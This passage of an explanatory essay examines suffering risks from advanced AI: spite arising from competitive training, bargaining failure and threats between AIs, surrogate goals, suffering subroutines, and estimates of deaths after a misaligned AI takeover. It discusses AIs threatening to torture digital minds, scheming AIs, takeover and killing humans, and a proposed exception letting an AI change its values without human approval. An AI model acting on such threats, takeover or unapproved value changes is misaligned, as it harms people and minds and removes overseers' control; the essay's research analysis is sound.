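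There are two other reasons to doubt that spite would be stable. A firm that could commit to always selling 4.8 units would earn the same 17.28 against a selfish rival without being spiteful. Spiteful populations may also be vulnerable to a "secret handshake", in which newcomers imitate the spiteful agents when they meet them but cooperate with each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues think the complexity of these strategies matters. In a single game, a fixed action wins because it is simpler than working out the best response to another agent's preferences. But an agent that plays many different games would need a separate action for each. In their simulations, when each extra rule carried a large enough penalty, evolution again favoured agents that applied a single altruistic or spiteful preference in every game. The secret handshake is also at a disadvantage, because it is more complicated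 than a fixed action. A general-purpose AI is more like the agent that plays many games.

Hidden spite can still evolve if selection compares agents in pairs. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) simulated 1,000 animals competing for a resource worth 0.4. Doves share the resource. A hawk takes all of it from a dove, but two hawks fight, which reduces their combined payoff by 0.6. When success depended only on how an animal did compared with the population average, the population settled at 667 hawks. When 10% of success depended instead on how the animal did compared with its opponent in each contest, there were 815 hawks. At 20%, the doves died out. The hawks took over because they harmed doves more than they harmed themselves. Each animal then lost 0.1 per contest on average, whereas two doves would have gained 0.2 each.

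### Competitive training of language models

One commenter on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* noted that language models had not yet gone through a phase of competition with other agents, so the comparison with evolution might not apply. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) have since trained language models this way, by having them play copies of themselves in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They wanted to improve the models' reasoning, but in such a game a desire to win and a desire to see the opponent lose lead to the same moves.

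*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models that began with cooperative tendencies but became opportunistic after ordinary reinforcement learning with other agents, and could then exploit even advanced commercial models. A different training method, which accounts for how opponents learn, made them more cooperative and harder to exploit. Unlike a spiteful agent, an opportunistic one would stop hurting others once it no longer benefited from doing so.

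To tell spite from selfishness, researchers could train an agent in competitive games, then offer it a chance to give up one point to make another agent lose two, in a setting where only its own score counts. A selfish agent would refuse. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), its researchers had investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, where the players' scores always add up to the same total, leads to spitefulness in general, but had not yet published this work. The evidence that competition produces spite therefore comes mainly from evolutionary models, and it is unclear how well these describe the training of language models.

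### Spite and the room for agreement

If AIs did become spiteful, they would find it harder to settle disputes. Suppose two agents have to divide 100 units of a resource. A fight would destroy 40 units and give each agent an even chance of winning the remaining 60. A selfish agent expects 30 units from a fight, so it accepts any share above that. Two selfish agents can therefore agree on any split between 30–70 and 70–30.

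Now suppose that each agent values its own share minus α times the other's. A fight is worth 30 − 30α to each of them, since each expects 30 units. A share of x is worth x − α(100 − x), so an agent prefers a settlement only if

x ≥ (30 + 70α)/(1 + α)

| Spite (α) | Least an agent will accept | Splits that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30–70 to 70–30 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 43.3–56.7 to 56.7–43.3 |
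| 1 | 50 | 50–50 only |
| 2 | 56.7 | None |

Spite has this effect because the destruction of resources matters less to a spiteful agent, since its rival loses them too, and victory is more attractive, since the rival gets nothing. If α is greater than 1, both agents fight even though one possible split would give each of them 20 more units than it can expect from fighting.

A doomsday weapon that would frighten selfish agents into a settlement would make a fight more attractive to two agents with the same α above 1. When both agents have the same α, their combined satisfaction is (1 − α) times the amount of the resource that survives. They therefore have something to gain by preserving the resource if α is below 1, but if it is above 1 the factor is negative and they are more satisfied in total when less survives.

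If only one agent is spiteful, the two can still agree in this example. A spiteful agent with an α of 1 demands at least 50 units and a selfish one at least 30. If they settle in the middle of the range, the spiteful agent gets 60 units, compared with 50 if it were selfish too. However spiteful it is, it never demands more than 70, so there is always a split that both accept. An agent can therefore benefit from being known as spiteful when the other is selfish, although two spiteful agents may destroy each other. Macé and colleagues also note that spite could make aligned AIs less likely to form the alliances they might need to deter misaligned ones.

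### Private information and commitment

Agents can end up fighting without any spite, because a settlement that would suit both may be hard to find. Private information is one obstacle. Suppose that two agents, A and B, are both selfish, and that A may be stronger than it looks. If A is weak, it has a 50% chance of winning a fight and will accept 30 units to settle. If A is strong, it has an 80% chance and will hold out for 48. B thinks there is a 20% chance that A is strong.

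B could offer 48 units, which A would accept whether weak or strong, and keep 52. Or it could offer 30. It would then keep 70 if A is weak, but have to fight if A is strong, with only a 20% chance of winning 60 units. On average, B gets 58.4 units by offering 30, so it takes the risk, and they fight one time in five. B would rather give a strong A 48 units than fight it, but A can't prevent the fight by claiming to be strong, because a weak A would make the same claim.

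AIs might be able to solve this problem by showing each other their code or military plans, but an agent that proves its strength this way may also reveal its weaknesses.

A second obstacle is that AIs may commit to incompatible demands, and greater ability may make this problem worse. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), imagines two AIs that can each build a successor bound to demand 60% of a resource. If there is a delay before either can check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand, so that together they demand 120% and neither can back down.

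Each AI could promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one, but it may fear that others would exploit this promise by demanding a lot. That fear would give it a reason to commit early and unconditionally.

### Threats against an AI that cares about suffering

These fights destroy resources but needn't involve much suffering. Threats could lead to more, because an effective threat targets whatever the other AI cares about. A paperclip maximiser might make concessions to protect its paperclips, but it has no reason to make them to prevent the torture of digital minds. An AI that shares human values does care about torture, so a rival could threaten to create minds and make them suffer. Threatening to destroy the aligned AI's resources might be less effective, since the worst result would be an empty universe.

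The rival could have an indifferent goal, such as making paperclips, and threaten suffering only to get more resources. The expected suffering from an indifferent goal, E[S | g], therefore depends on which other agents exist. Aligning one AI could give its unaligned rivals a reason to threaten more suffering. Macé and colleagues also expect conflict between AIs to do the most damage to the future when at least one of them is fairly well aligned. If none is, the AIs may disregard human preferences whether they fight or not.

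If the target gives in, the threatener has no reason to cause the suffering. The danger is that the target refuses and the threatener carries out its threat. Suppose the threatener would gain 20 units if the target gave in, and would spend 5 units on carrying out the threat if it didn't. If the target gives in with probability p, the threat is worthwhile when

20p > 5(1 − p)

that is, when p is above 20%. A target that was certain to refuse, and could prove it, would give nobody a reason to threaten it. But the threatener may misjudge the target, or may have committed itself before it learned of the target's policy.

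Without a commitment, a selfish threatener has no reason to follow through after a refusal, because it would spend 5 units and get nothing back. A spiteful threatener prefers to follow through if it values the target's distress at more than 5 units, so other agents have good reason to believe its threat from the start. Spite therefore makes threats more credible and more likely to be carried out.

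These risks require at least two powerful agents. If the first AI to gain lasting power shuts out its rivals, there may be nobody left to threaten it.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

One proposed defence against threats is for an agent to adopt a surrogate goal, an added aversion to some harmless outcome that doesn't matter by its original standards. Suppose an aligned AI builds a successor that is also averse to the construction of blank concrete spheres. A rival can then threaten to build many spheres instead of threatening to torture minds. If the successor refuses to give in, the rival builds the spheres and nobody suffers.

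This resembles the decoy that Yudkowsky considered as a protection against a flipped sign, but here the rival has to prefer the decoy. Suppose the successor is 50% likely to give in to either threat, and the rival would lose 4.9 units by building the spheres and 5 by carrying out the torture. The rival can expect to gain 7.55 units by threatening to build spheres and 7.5 by threatening torture, so it chooses the spheres. If the successor were only 40% likely to give in over the spheres, the rival could expect only 5.06 units from that threat and would threaten torture instead. The successor therefore has to give in to threats against the surrogate goal about as readily as to threats against its original one. DiGiovanni notes that an AI could follow such a policy without changing its preferences.

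Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The change is "safe" if this is true however the parties would have bargained without it. Even very advanced AIs might fail to agree on a fair division, but a safe Pareto improvement only requires them to agree on a way to make their disagreement less damaging.

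Renegotiation is another example. Suppose two AIs are deciding what values to give a more powerful successor. A demands 50% of the say, whatever happens. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but each also commits to a less destructive alternative that applies only if the other has made a similar commitment. Since the demands are incompatible, each then tries to take over without using a doomsday device. They still fight, but both do better than if B had set off the device. In another version, they simulate a war and accept the result.

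Extreme spite would rule out this kind of improvement. In the 100-unit example, a simulated war would save the 40 units that a real one destroys. But if both agents have an α of 1 or more, saving those units can't make one more satisfied without making the other less so. Safe Pareto improvements therefore work better if AIs are not too spiteful.

### How safe Pareto improvements can fail

Even if all parties would gain from a safe Pareto improvement, each may have reasons not to take part. One reason is that parties may demand more when conflict is less destructive, much as insured people may take more risks. If two selfish agents know that a simulated war will replace the real one, each can expect 50 units instead of 30 if it refuses to settle. Neither will then accept less than 50, so the range of possible agreements shrinks to an even split. To avoid this, the agents have to bargain as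 if a failure to agree would still destroy 40 units, and each has to convince the other that it is doing so.

It isn't clear what would count as proof. DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards. An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it would also have made that demand had it known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% in either case, but would have demanded only 50% if it hadn't expected the counterpart to join, meets the first standard but not the second. If the counterpart then stays out, the prospect of a safe Pareto improvement has made a real conflict more likely by raising the agent's demand.

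The agents may also come into conflict over which improvement to adopt. One might prefer a simulated war and the other a coin toss. DiGiovanni and two colleagues showed in 2024 that agents can overcome this with a method that leaves each agent no worse off than if it had given in completely. But the result assumes that agents commit themselves at the same time, can check how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and don't expect agents who refuse to use the method to bargain harder against those who use it.

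Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. An agent may do better with a surrogate goal than under its default policy, but some third policy, such as a different change to its goals, might be better still. Finding an improvement can also be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied improvements based on promises that others can verify afterwards. For some types of promise, there is no known efficient general method for determining even whether an improvement exists.

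AIs or their developers might also rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which seems sensible. But if a war between AIs then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. An AI might also rule out surrogate goals by first deciding how hard to bargain, because they arguably work only if the AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

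DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on. He finds that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief first report on whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out such improvements. According to the update, a lack of staff is holding the work back.

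### Influence over the goals of a misaligned AI

Most alignment researchers try to make AI want what people want. Macé and colleagues ask whether developers who fail at this could at least keep the AI from being spiteful. They focus on preferences because an AI will generally try to preserve the ones it has, so a small influence on them during training might last indefinitely.

Some of their suggestions follow directly from the ways spite could arise. Developers could choose between competing models by each model's own score rather than by which one wins. They could replace zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, reward agents for helping each other, and remove needless retaliation from the examples that models imitate. They could also search for situations that make a model spiteful, and penalise it there. This might catch harsh punishments that never come up in ordinary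 training.

Deciding what to penalise is harder. An AI that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit, so developers need to distinguish punishment meant as a deterrent from punishment for its own sake. They would also need to show that their changes don't make the AI much less capable, or competitors may not adopt them.

Whether any of this would affect a misaligned AI depends partly on path dependence, the extent to which the final goal depends on what the network learned early on. If path dependence is high, developers would have to influence the rough motives that an AI forms early in training, so two things must be true:

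- They can predict well enough which motives a given kind of training will produce.
- They can predict whether those motives will lead to a more or a less spiteful final goal.

The second condition may be harder to meet. Nate Soares, for instance, argues that early motives will combine into a coherent goal in highly unpredictable ways. Macé and colleagues think the debate is too undeveloped to settle this.

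If path dependence is low, developers might instead reduce spite by choosing a less competitive objective, even if that objective is wrong in other ways. An AI that wants to beat everyone else has a reason to harm them, whereas one that wants a high score of its own may not. This also has two conditions:

- The inductive bias doesn't favour schemers, whose real goals could be spiteful whatever objective the developers chose.
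- The goal that the AI learns from the objective carries over to new situations as the developers intended.

In a post listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, Riché and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to encourage better motives in an agent without making it perform worse, because different motives can earn the same reward. For example, an agent might win a game because it likes solving problems or because it likes beating people. Encouraging the first motive would give the agent less reason to deceive its developers than trying to stop it from getting a high score would.

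Reducing spite could also backfire. In the division of 100 units, a spiteful agent got 60 from a selfish rival instead of 50, so an aligned AI with a reputation for harmlessness may have to accept worse deals from misaligned ones. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other AIs may not know how spiteful an AI is, or may have made their own commitments before they find out. The problem also doesn't arise if the AI that becomes less spiteful is misaligned, which is the case they mainly have in mind. Even so, they think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

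## Goals indifferent to suffering

An AI can cause vast suffering without being malicious and without having values close to human ones. Neither a paperclip maximiser nor a pure fitness-seeker wants to hurt anyone, but if the most efficient way to make paperclips or secure a reward involves minds that suffer, neither has a reason to choose another way.

An AI indifferent to suffering could cause it on a vast scale in digital minds only if those minds can suffer and their suffering is either useful to the AI or a side effect of something useful. The AI must also have no reason to remove the suffering. It would have no moral reason, but it could have a practical one, for example if suffering made the minds work badly.

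### Simulations of people and animals

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom wrote about "mind crime", in which an AI mistreats morally important processes inside its own computations. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* lists this as one of three ways Bostrom thinks a superintelligence project could end in existential catastrophe. Another is infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns much of the universe into equipment for pursuing its goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser might fill galaxies with factories. It would also commit mind crime if the computers running those factories contained minds that suffered.

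An AI might create such minds to predict people. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains that the best predictive model of a human could be so detailed that it is a person too. Sotala and Gloor describe how an AI could put these models into various situations to study human psychology, then destroy them. It might also simulate alien civilisations that it expects to meet or that might be simulating it. LessWrong's entry on mindcrime gives the extreme example of Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that runs many possible simulations of the world to see which ones match reality. The entry calls this example unrealistic.

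Simulating living people to predict their behavior would probably not cause enough suffering to count as an s-risk. Suppose an AI searches for the most persuasive message for each of the world's 8 billion people by testing 1,000 messages on a simulation of each person, for one minute per message. That adds up to about 17 hours of simulated life per person. Even if every minute were agony, the total would be small compared with all the suffering in Earth's history.

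Simulations of evolution could be much worse. Sotala and Gloor suggest that an AI might simulate the history of life on Earth to gain scientific information or to estimate whether it will encounter other civilisations. If the simulated animals could suffer like real ones, each complete run would contain about as much animal suffering as there has been on Earth.

These simulations could involve suffering only if they were detailed enough to contain minds, and an AI could probably answer many of its questions with cruder models. Weather forecasters don't track every molecule of air, and language models predict much of what people write without simulating their brains cell by cell. An AI that wanted to know how often intelligence evolves might not need to simulate what a gazelle feels when a lion catches it. Once it had taken over, it would also have less need to predict humans, because they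 could no longer stop it.

### Worker programs that learn from pain

A powerful AI would probably delegate work to robots and smaller programs. In 2011 Brian Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" for processes like these that might suffer (a subroutine is a part of a program that performs one task). He credits Carl Shulman with the idea that they might matter morally. Any suffering would be a side effect of how the process works, rather than a result of modeling an animal, as with a simulated gazelle.

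Sotala and Gloor argue that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so. If pain were also the most efficient way to control worker programs, an AI indifferent to suffering would use it. Humans have empathy because it helped their ancestors live together, but an AI with no equals may have no use for empathy.

The workers might also have few pleasures to make up for the pain. Sotala and Gloor cite a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson in which negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration that build up an individual's skills, health and friendships. An AI that needed obedient workers might have a use for the specific responses but little use for play and exploration.

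In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik imagines an AI that sets up rival research teams to work on string theory and gives more computing power to the most successful. The teams could learn from small pleasures at each discovery, or live in constant discomfort and get temporary relief when they found something. Tomasik calls these designs gradients of bliss and gradients of agony.

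A fact about reinforcement learning suggests that an AI could get the same work from either design. Suppose that an agent values a policy π by the total reward it expects, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before:

V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

If the designer of a reinforcement learning agent adds a constant k to every reward in a task that never ends, the value of every policy changes by the same amount, k/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and k at −10, every policy loses 1,000 points, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The agent therefore behaves the same whether its rewards are mostly positive or mostly negative. If it can end the task, though, negative rewards give it a reason to stop early. Nobody knows whether a negative number in a learning algorithm has anything to do with feeling bad. If it does, a humane designer could use mostly positive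 rewards and get the same behavior, while an AI indifferent to suffering might use either kind.

Much simpler processes might count morally too. In Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, Tomasik considers an operating system that stops a program before it finishes, frustrating the program's very basic goal. He gives today's software almost no moral weight and is undecided about how much the enormous numbers of such processes in a future civilisation would matter.

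Counting their frustrated goals is also rather arbitrary. If 20 programs write to the same part of a disk in turn, 19 have their work overwritten. That makes 19 frustrated goals if each program's goal was to keep its own data on the disk, but none if the goal was only for the disk to contain some data.

If very simple processes matter morally, an indifferent AI might not be worse than an aligned one. Tomasik notes that a utopia full of simulated humans could contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies of paperclip factories, because human brains have many sophisticated parts. The amount of suffering would then depend more on how much computation the future contains than on how kind its rulers are.

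### Digital minds that work for a living

A third possibility is that an AI, or an economy, runs a large population of complete minds for what they produce. Bostrom imagined a world in which most minds are uploads, digital copies of human brains, that work constantly. The most productive workers might be anxious or miserable rather than happy, and competition would then favour them. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor object that his argument depends on economic pressure happening to favour well-being.

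Sotala and Gloor also give a reason to expect that the coincidence won't happen. A good life may need many things to go right, while one serious problem can ruin it. If a happy mind needed ten conditions and each had an independent 90% chance of being met by luck, only about 35% of minds would be happy. Bad experiences also tend to affect people more strongly than good ones, and for longer. But people in bad conditions are often more satisfied than outsiders expect. They cite a study in which people living in Calcutta's slums were satisfied with many aspects of their lives, though it measured how people judged their lives more than how much they suffered.

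This scenario is weakest in assuming that an indifferent AI would need human-like workers. Tomasik expects workers built for a task to enjoy doing it as much as possible. People dislike effort because their ancestors had to save energy, and a purpose-built worker needn't share this dislike, though it might find wasted effort mildly unpleasant. Copied humans are more likely to be miserable, but an AI would have reason to use them only if they took fewer resources or were more useful than anything it could design. That could be true for a while after brain copying becomes possible, but it is less plausible for a superintelligence with thousands of years to improve its designs.

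### Whether digital minds can suffer

These scenarios all depend on computers being able to suffer. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, which introduces the debate about duties to digital minds, includes the question of whether such minds are possible. People who disagree about this have no test that both sides would accept.

People who think software could be conscious usually argue that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever it is made of. According to global workspace theory, for example, unconscious processes in the brain compete, and consciousness arises when information from the winning process is broadcast to all the others. Stan Franklin, who helped build a program that works this way, called it "functionally conscious" but did not think it had experiences. According to a summary of a conversation that Tomasik cites, the philosopher David Chalmers thought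 it would be a big leap to conclude that every system with a global workspace is conscious, even if information in the brain is conscious only when it is in one. Tomasik rejects the distinction between functional consciousness and experience, and believes that all systems are at least slightly conscious.

Suffering may also require more than consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger lists four conditions:

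- The system is conscious.
- It experiences the suffering as its own.
- The experience is unpleasant.
- The system can't doubt that the experience is real.

A sense of self is the hardest condition for simple programs to meet. Tomasik thinks suffering doesn't require one, because a depressed person may feel that everything is bad without thinking of the badness as their own. He also thinks simple systems would easily meet the last condition, since doubting an experience takes sophisticated thought. Metzinger (2016) presents his account in *Suffering* as only a first, rudimentary version.

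Philosophers also disagree about whether suffering has to be felt. Brady, in *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering*, argues that it does. Carruthers, in *Suffering without Subjectivity*, argues that a creature could suffer even if it has no subjective experience. He is writing about animals, but if the same is true of software, showing that a program has no subjective experience would not show that it can't suffer.

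For s-risks, how simple a process can be and still suffer matters as much as whether digital suffering is possible. If a basic algorithm is enough, an AI that ignored the issue would probably create a great deal of suffering by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, suffering subroutines would be rarer, but a detailed simulation of a human would still have that self-model. Doubts about digital sentience also apply to other kinds of goal, since Tomasik's misconfigured minds and the victims of threats between AIs might be digital too. A low probability of digital suffering therefore reduces the expected total from most kinds of goal, but it may not much change which kind contributes the most.

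### The efficiency objection

The main objection is that an AI able to fill galaxies with workers could also design workers that don't suffer. Sotala and Gloor discuss a version by Ben West, who thinks people who tolerate cruelty are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farms exist because they produce meat efficiently. If growing meat from cells became cheaper, the same desire for efficiency would lead people to close them, just as machines reduced the demand for forced labour. West accepts that efficiency could also favour suffering in some cases.

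Tomasik suggests that an AI might not need workers that learn by trial and error if it could calculate the best action directly, as engineers can when they know the payoffs and probabilities of each result. He doubts that this would work for complicated problems that depend on a lot of specific data, and he expects an AI to need supervisors and workers for physical projects in any case.

The usual reply is that evolution produced a vast number of designs and pain persisted. This is some evidence that pain is useful, but evolution could only make small changes to existing animals, which had to protect a single, fragile body. Injury matters less to a program that can restore itself from a backup. Engineers can also achieve the same function without copying what evolved, as aircraft fly without feathers. The comparison with evolution is stronger if the AI creates its workers by a similar process,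 such as today's machine learning, which keeps whatever works without anyone needing to understand why.

The other part of the reply is that an indifferent AI gains nothing by avoiding suffering as such. Suppose it needs N workers. A design that suffers costs c_s per worker, a painless one costs c_p, and it would cost D to develop the painless design. The AI switches only if

N(c_s − c_p) > D

Suffering doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose there are 10^15 workers and each requires about 1 unit. If the painless design saves a thousandth of a unit per worker, the AI would use up to 10^12 units to develop it. If the painless design requires a thousandth of a unit more per worker, the AI will never use it, and all 10^15 workers will suffer to save 0.1%.

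The formula partly supports the objection. With so many workers, even tiny savings per worker would justify a lot of research, so suffering that only wastes energy would probably disappear. Any suffering that remained would either be useful or use no extra resources. How much would remain depends on facts about minds that nobody yet knows, so the efficiency objection makes vast suffering from indifferent goals less likely but doesn't rule it out.

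Slight concern for the workers could change the result. If the AI treated each worker's suffering as equivalent to losing two thousandths of a unit, it would use the painless design even if that design needed a thousandth of a unit more per worker, provided development took less than 10^12 units. But concern about suffering isn't always enough. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that wants to maximise happiness minus suffering and is in a hurry to colonise space. By one of Bostrom's estimates, each second of delay loses 10^14 potential lives. If painless robots took one more day to design, about 8.6 × 10^18 potential lives would be lost, so this AI might send robots that suffer.

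### What happens to living humans

Whether an AI might care slightly is also central to a debate about what would happen to people after a takeover. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone. Living things contain energy it could use, and the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the sun to collect its power. People might also build a second superintelligence, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever. Horses became much rarer after the car was invented, and those that remain exist because some people like them.

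Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment that the AI would gain very little by killing people. He guesses that the extra resources would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the total. Sparing humanity would mainly slow the AI's industrial growth, because it would have to keep the Earth habitable, and he expects a delay closer to a month than a year. He argues that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that humanity spends more than that on all sorts of things it barely cares about. An AI with messy preferences could easily care that much about the civilisation that created it.

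Christiano still puts the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50%. He thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die is a war between AIs, in which a few days' advantage could decide who wins. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no safer way to defeat them, and some AIs might be impatient or dislike humans.

Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no concern for humans. He thinks that giving an AI even a little of the right kind of concern is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI that cared about something like humans might replace people with versions it liked better, which he would count as killing them.

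Ryan Greenblatt gives more detailed estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about 50% of living people to die on average, and he puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at about 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into very different people. The table gives his three main causes. The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction.

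| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| The AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The estimate for industrial expansion depends mainly on how likely the AIs are to have a motive to keep people alive. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small one, either because they care or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for it. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, for instance because competing AIs couldn't risk any delay. Together these give about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is sufficient. He then raises this slightly because the AIs might care a lot more or might not want to expand quickly.

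A reader who accepted most of this reasoning put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10% to 15%, and the chance of concern that comes from training at about 1%. With 15% instead of 85% in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that a small motive saves people from industrial expansion falls from about 70% to 12%. Nearly all of the difference comes from this one number, for which there is no direct evidence. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative.

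### Whether survival would be good

People could survive a misaligned AI without having good lives. In the companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider what might happen if an AI spent a billionth of its resources on giving free people what they want. It might grant any wish, including one for the end of humanity. It might satisfy people's desire for revenge as readily as their desire for love, or hold them to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years. It might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. They argue that an AI could "care a little" in many different ways, and that its other preferences would influence which.

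These examples don't show that most kinds of slight concern would be bad for people. If an AI left a habitable Earth alone, its inhabitants would live much as they do today, though without control over their future. This could be a good outcome for the survivors but a great loss compared with what humanity might have achieved. But if an AI's messy preferences might include a trace of kindness, they might also include a trace of cruelty. If it picked up both from human text, the people it spared could be worse off than if it had been completely indifferent and killed them.

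The treatment of human survivors would add little to total suffering in most s-risk scenarios. A single star might support 10^25 minds, about a quadrillion times the eight billion people on Earth. Even if an AI tormented everyone on Earth for a lifetime, the suffering would probably not exceed that of all the animals that have ever lived, unless the AI also copied its victims or kept them alive for an extremely long time.

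S-risks depend more on whether the AI's concern extends to the minds it creates. Sotala and Gloor use the term anthropocentrism for caring only about humans, or about minds sufficiently like theirs. An anthropocentric AI could keep everyone on Earth safe and comfortable while elsewhere it ran workers and simulated animals that suffered. An AI with a slight aversion to suffering in general might choose painless workers but give living people no special protection. Preventing vast suffering could therefore require a different kind of concern than saving humanity does.

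## How likely vast suffering is compared with extinction

Near misses and malicious goals can account for most of the expected suffering only if they aren't too unlikely. Researchers have often estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction, but hardly anyone has published a probability for an outcome worse than extinction.

### What the surveys measure

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times to collect their forecasts. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, another companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a result from the 2022 survey, which 738 researchers answered. In 2023, 2,778 researchers answered, a response rate of 15%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports one of the results. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked leaders in AI safety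 for a similar estimate. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, instead asked experts about the welfare of digital minds.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 738 AI researchers, 2022 | Chance that the outcome of AI will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 48% gave at least 10% |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Half gave 5% or more |
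| 59 leaders in AI safety, 2026 | Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |
| 52 experts on digital minds and related fields, 2025 | Overall balance of digital minds' welfare ten years after the first one exists | 20% expected it to be negative |

"Extremely bad" could include a future full of suffering, but the example in brackets points people towards extinction. The organisers later thought the wording ambiguous. They had also asked some of the 2022 respondents explicitly about extinction, and the median answers were 5% for extinction from AI in general and 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment because people fail to control AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a catastrophe, so it can't be twice as likely as all of them combined. Different people answered the two questions, and many of their answers were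 close to the median, so a gap of that size between two surveys may mean very little.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk. A survey about vast suffering would face the same objection, probably more strongly.

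The 2026 estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and the respondents didn't agree on what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought people could lose control permanently without the future being bad. The respondents had all chosen to attend a meeting on existential risk, so they were probably more worried than most experts.

Some estimates are also conditional. In the 2021 *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, researchers estimated the probability of five scenarios, assuming an existential catastrophe had happened. If someone gives a scenario 20% on that assumption and thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, their overall estimate for the scenario is 2%.

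The survey by Caviola and Saad comes closest to addressing suffering, but the 20% is a share of respondents, not a probability. Respondents assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine learning system built by 2040, then rated the balance of welfare from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5, slightly positive. The question wasn't about misaligned AI, and a negative balance after ten years need not be an s-risk. In the median forecast, digital minds would have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years of the first one. If those minds were miserable, it would be a moral disaster, but in a few years they would probably not suffer more than all the animals in Earth's history. A positive balance after ten years also doesn't rule out an s-risk later.

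### Estimates of outcomes worse than extinction

In *S-risks*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers some future suffering very likely, potentially on a far larger scale than anything so far. But it guesses that an outcome worse than extinction is much less likely than extinction itself. It gives no figure for either judgement. DiGiovanni, who wants more people to work on s-risks, agrees that the worst ones seem much less likely than extinction.

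The available estimates are very rough. One contributor to an online forum put the chance of an s-risk at about a tenth of the chance that several AIs become powerful around the same time, and called this a wild guess. An alignment researcher has published a guess of 22% for an AI takeover. The same researcher guessed 15% for humanity ruining its future in some other way, without most people dying, during a period of rapid technological change. The 15% includes a permanent dystopia, but also unwise commitments that might involve no suffering. Greenblatt's estimates of deaths after a takeover don't cover the suffering of digital minds.

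The definition of an s-risk can change an estimate of its probability more than evidence does. Suppose someone believes the future has a 30% chance of containing more suffering than Earth's history, and a 1% chance of being worse than an empty universe. They could report either number as the probability of an s-risk. The 30% figure can't be compared directly with the probability of extinction, because it includes futures that many people would be glad to see.

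### The argument that extreme suffering is rare

Most ways of arranging matter contain no minds, so an AI with a randomly chosen goal would probably fill the universe with something like paperclips, which is far from both the best and the worst futures. To fill it with agony on purpose, the AI would need a goal that refers to minds, an accurate idea of what makes them suffer, and a reason to keep them alive. It would need nearly the same things to create happiness on that scale. If developers find it hard to build an AI that creates a flourishing world, they are unlikely to accidentally build one that creates vast suffering.

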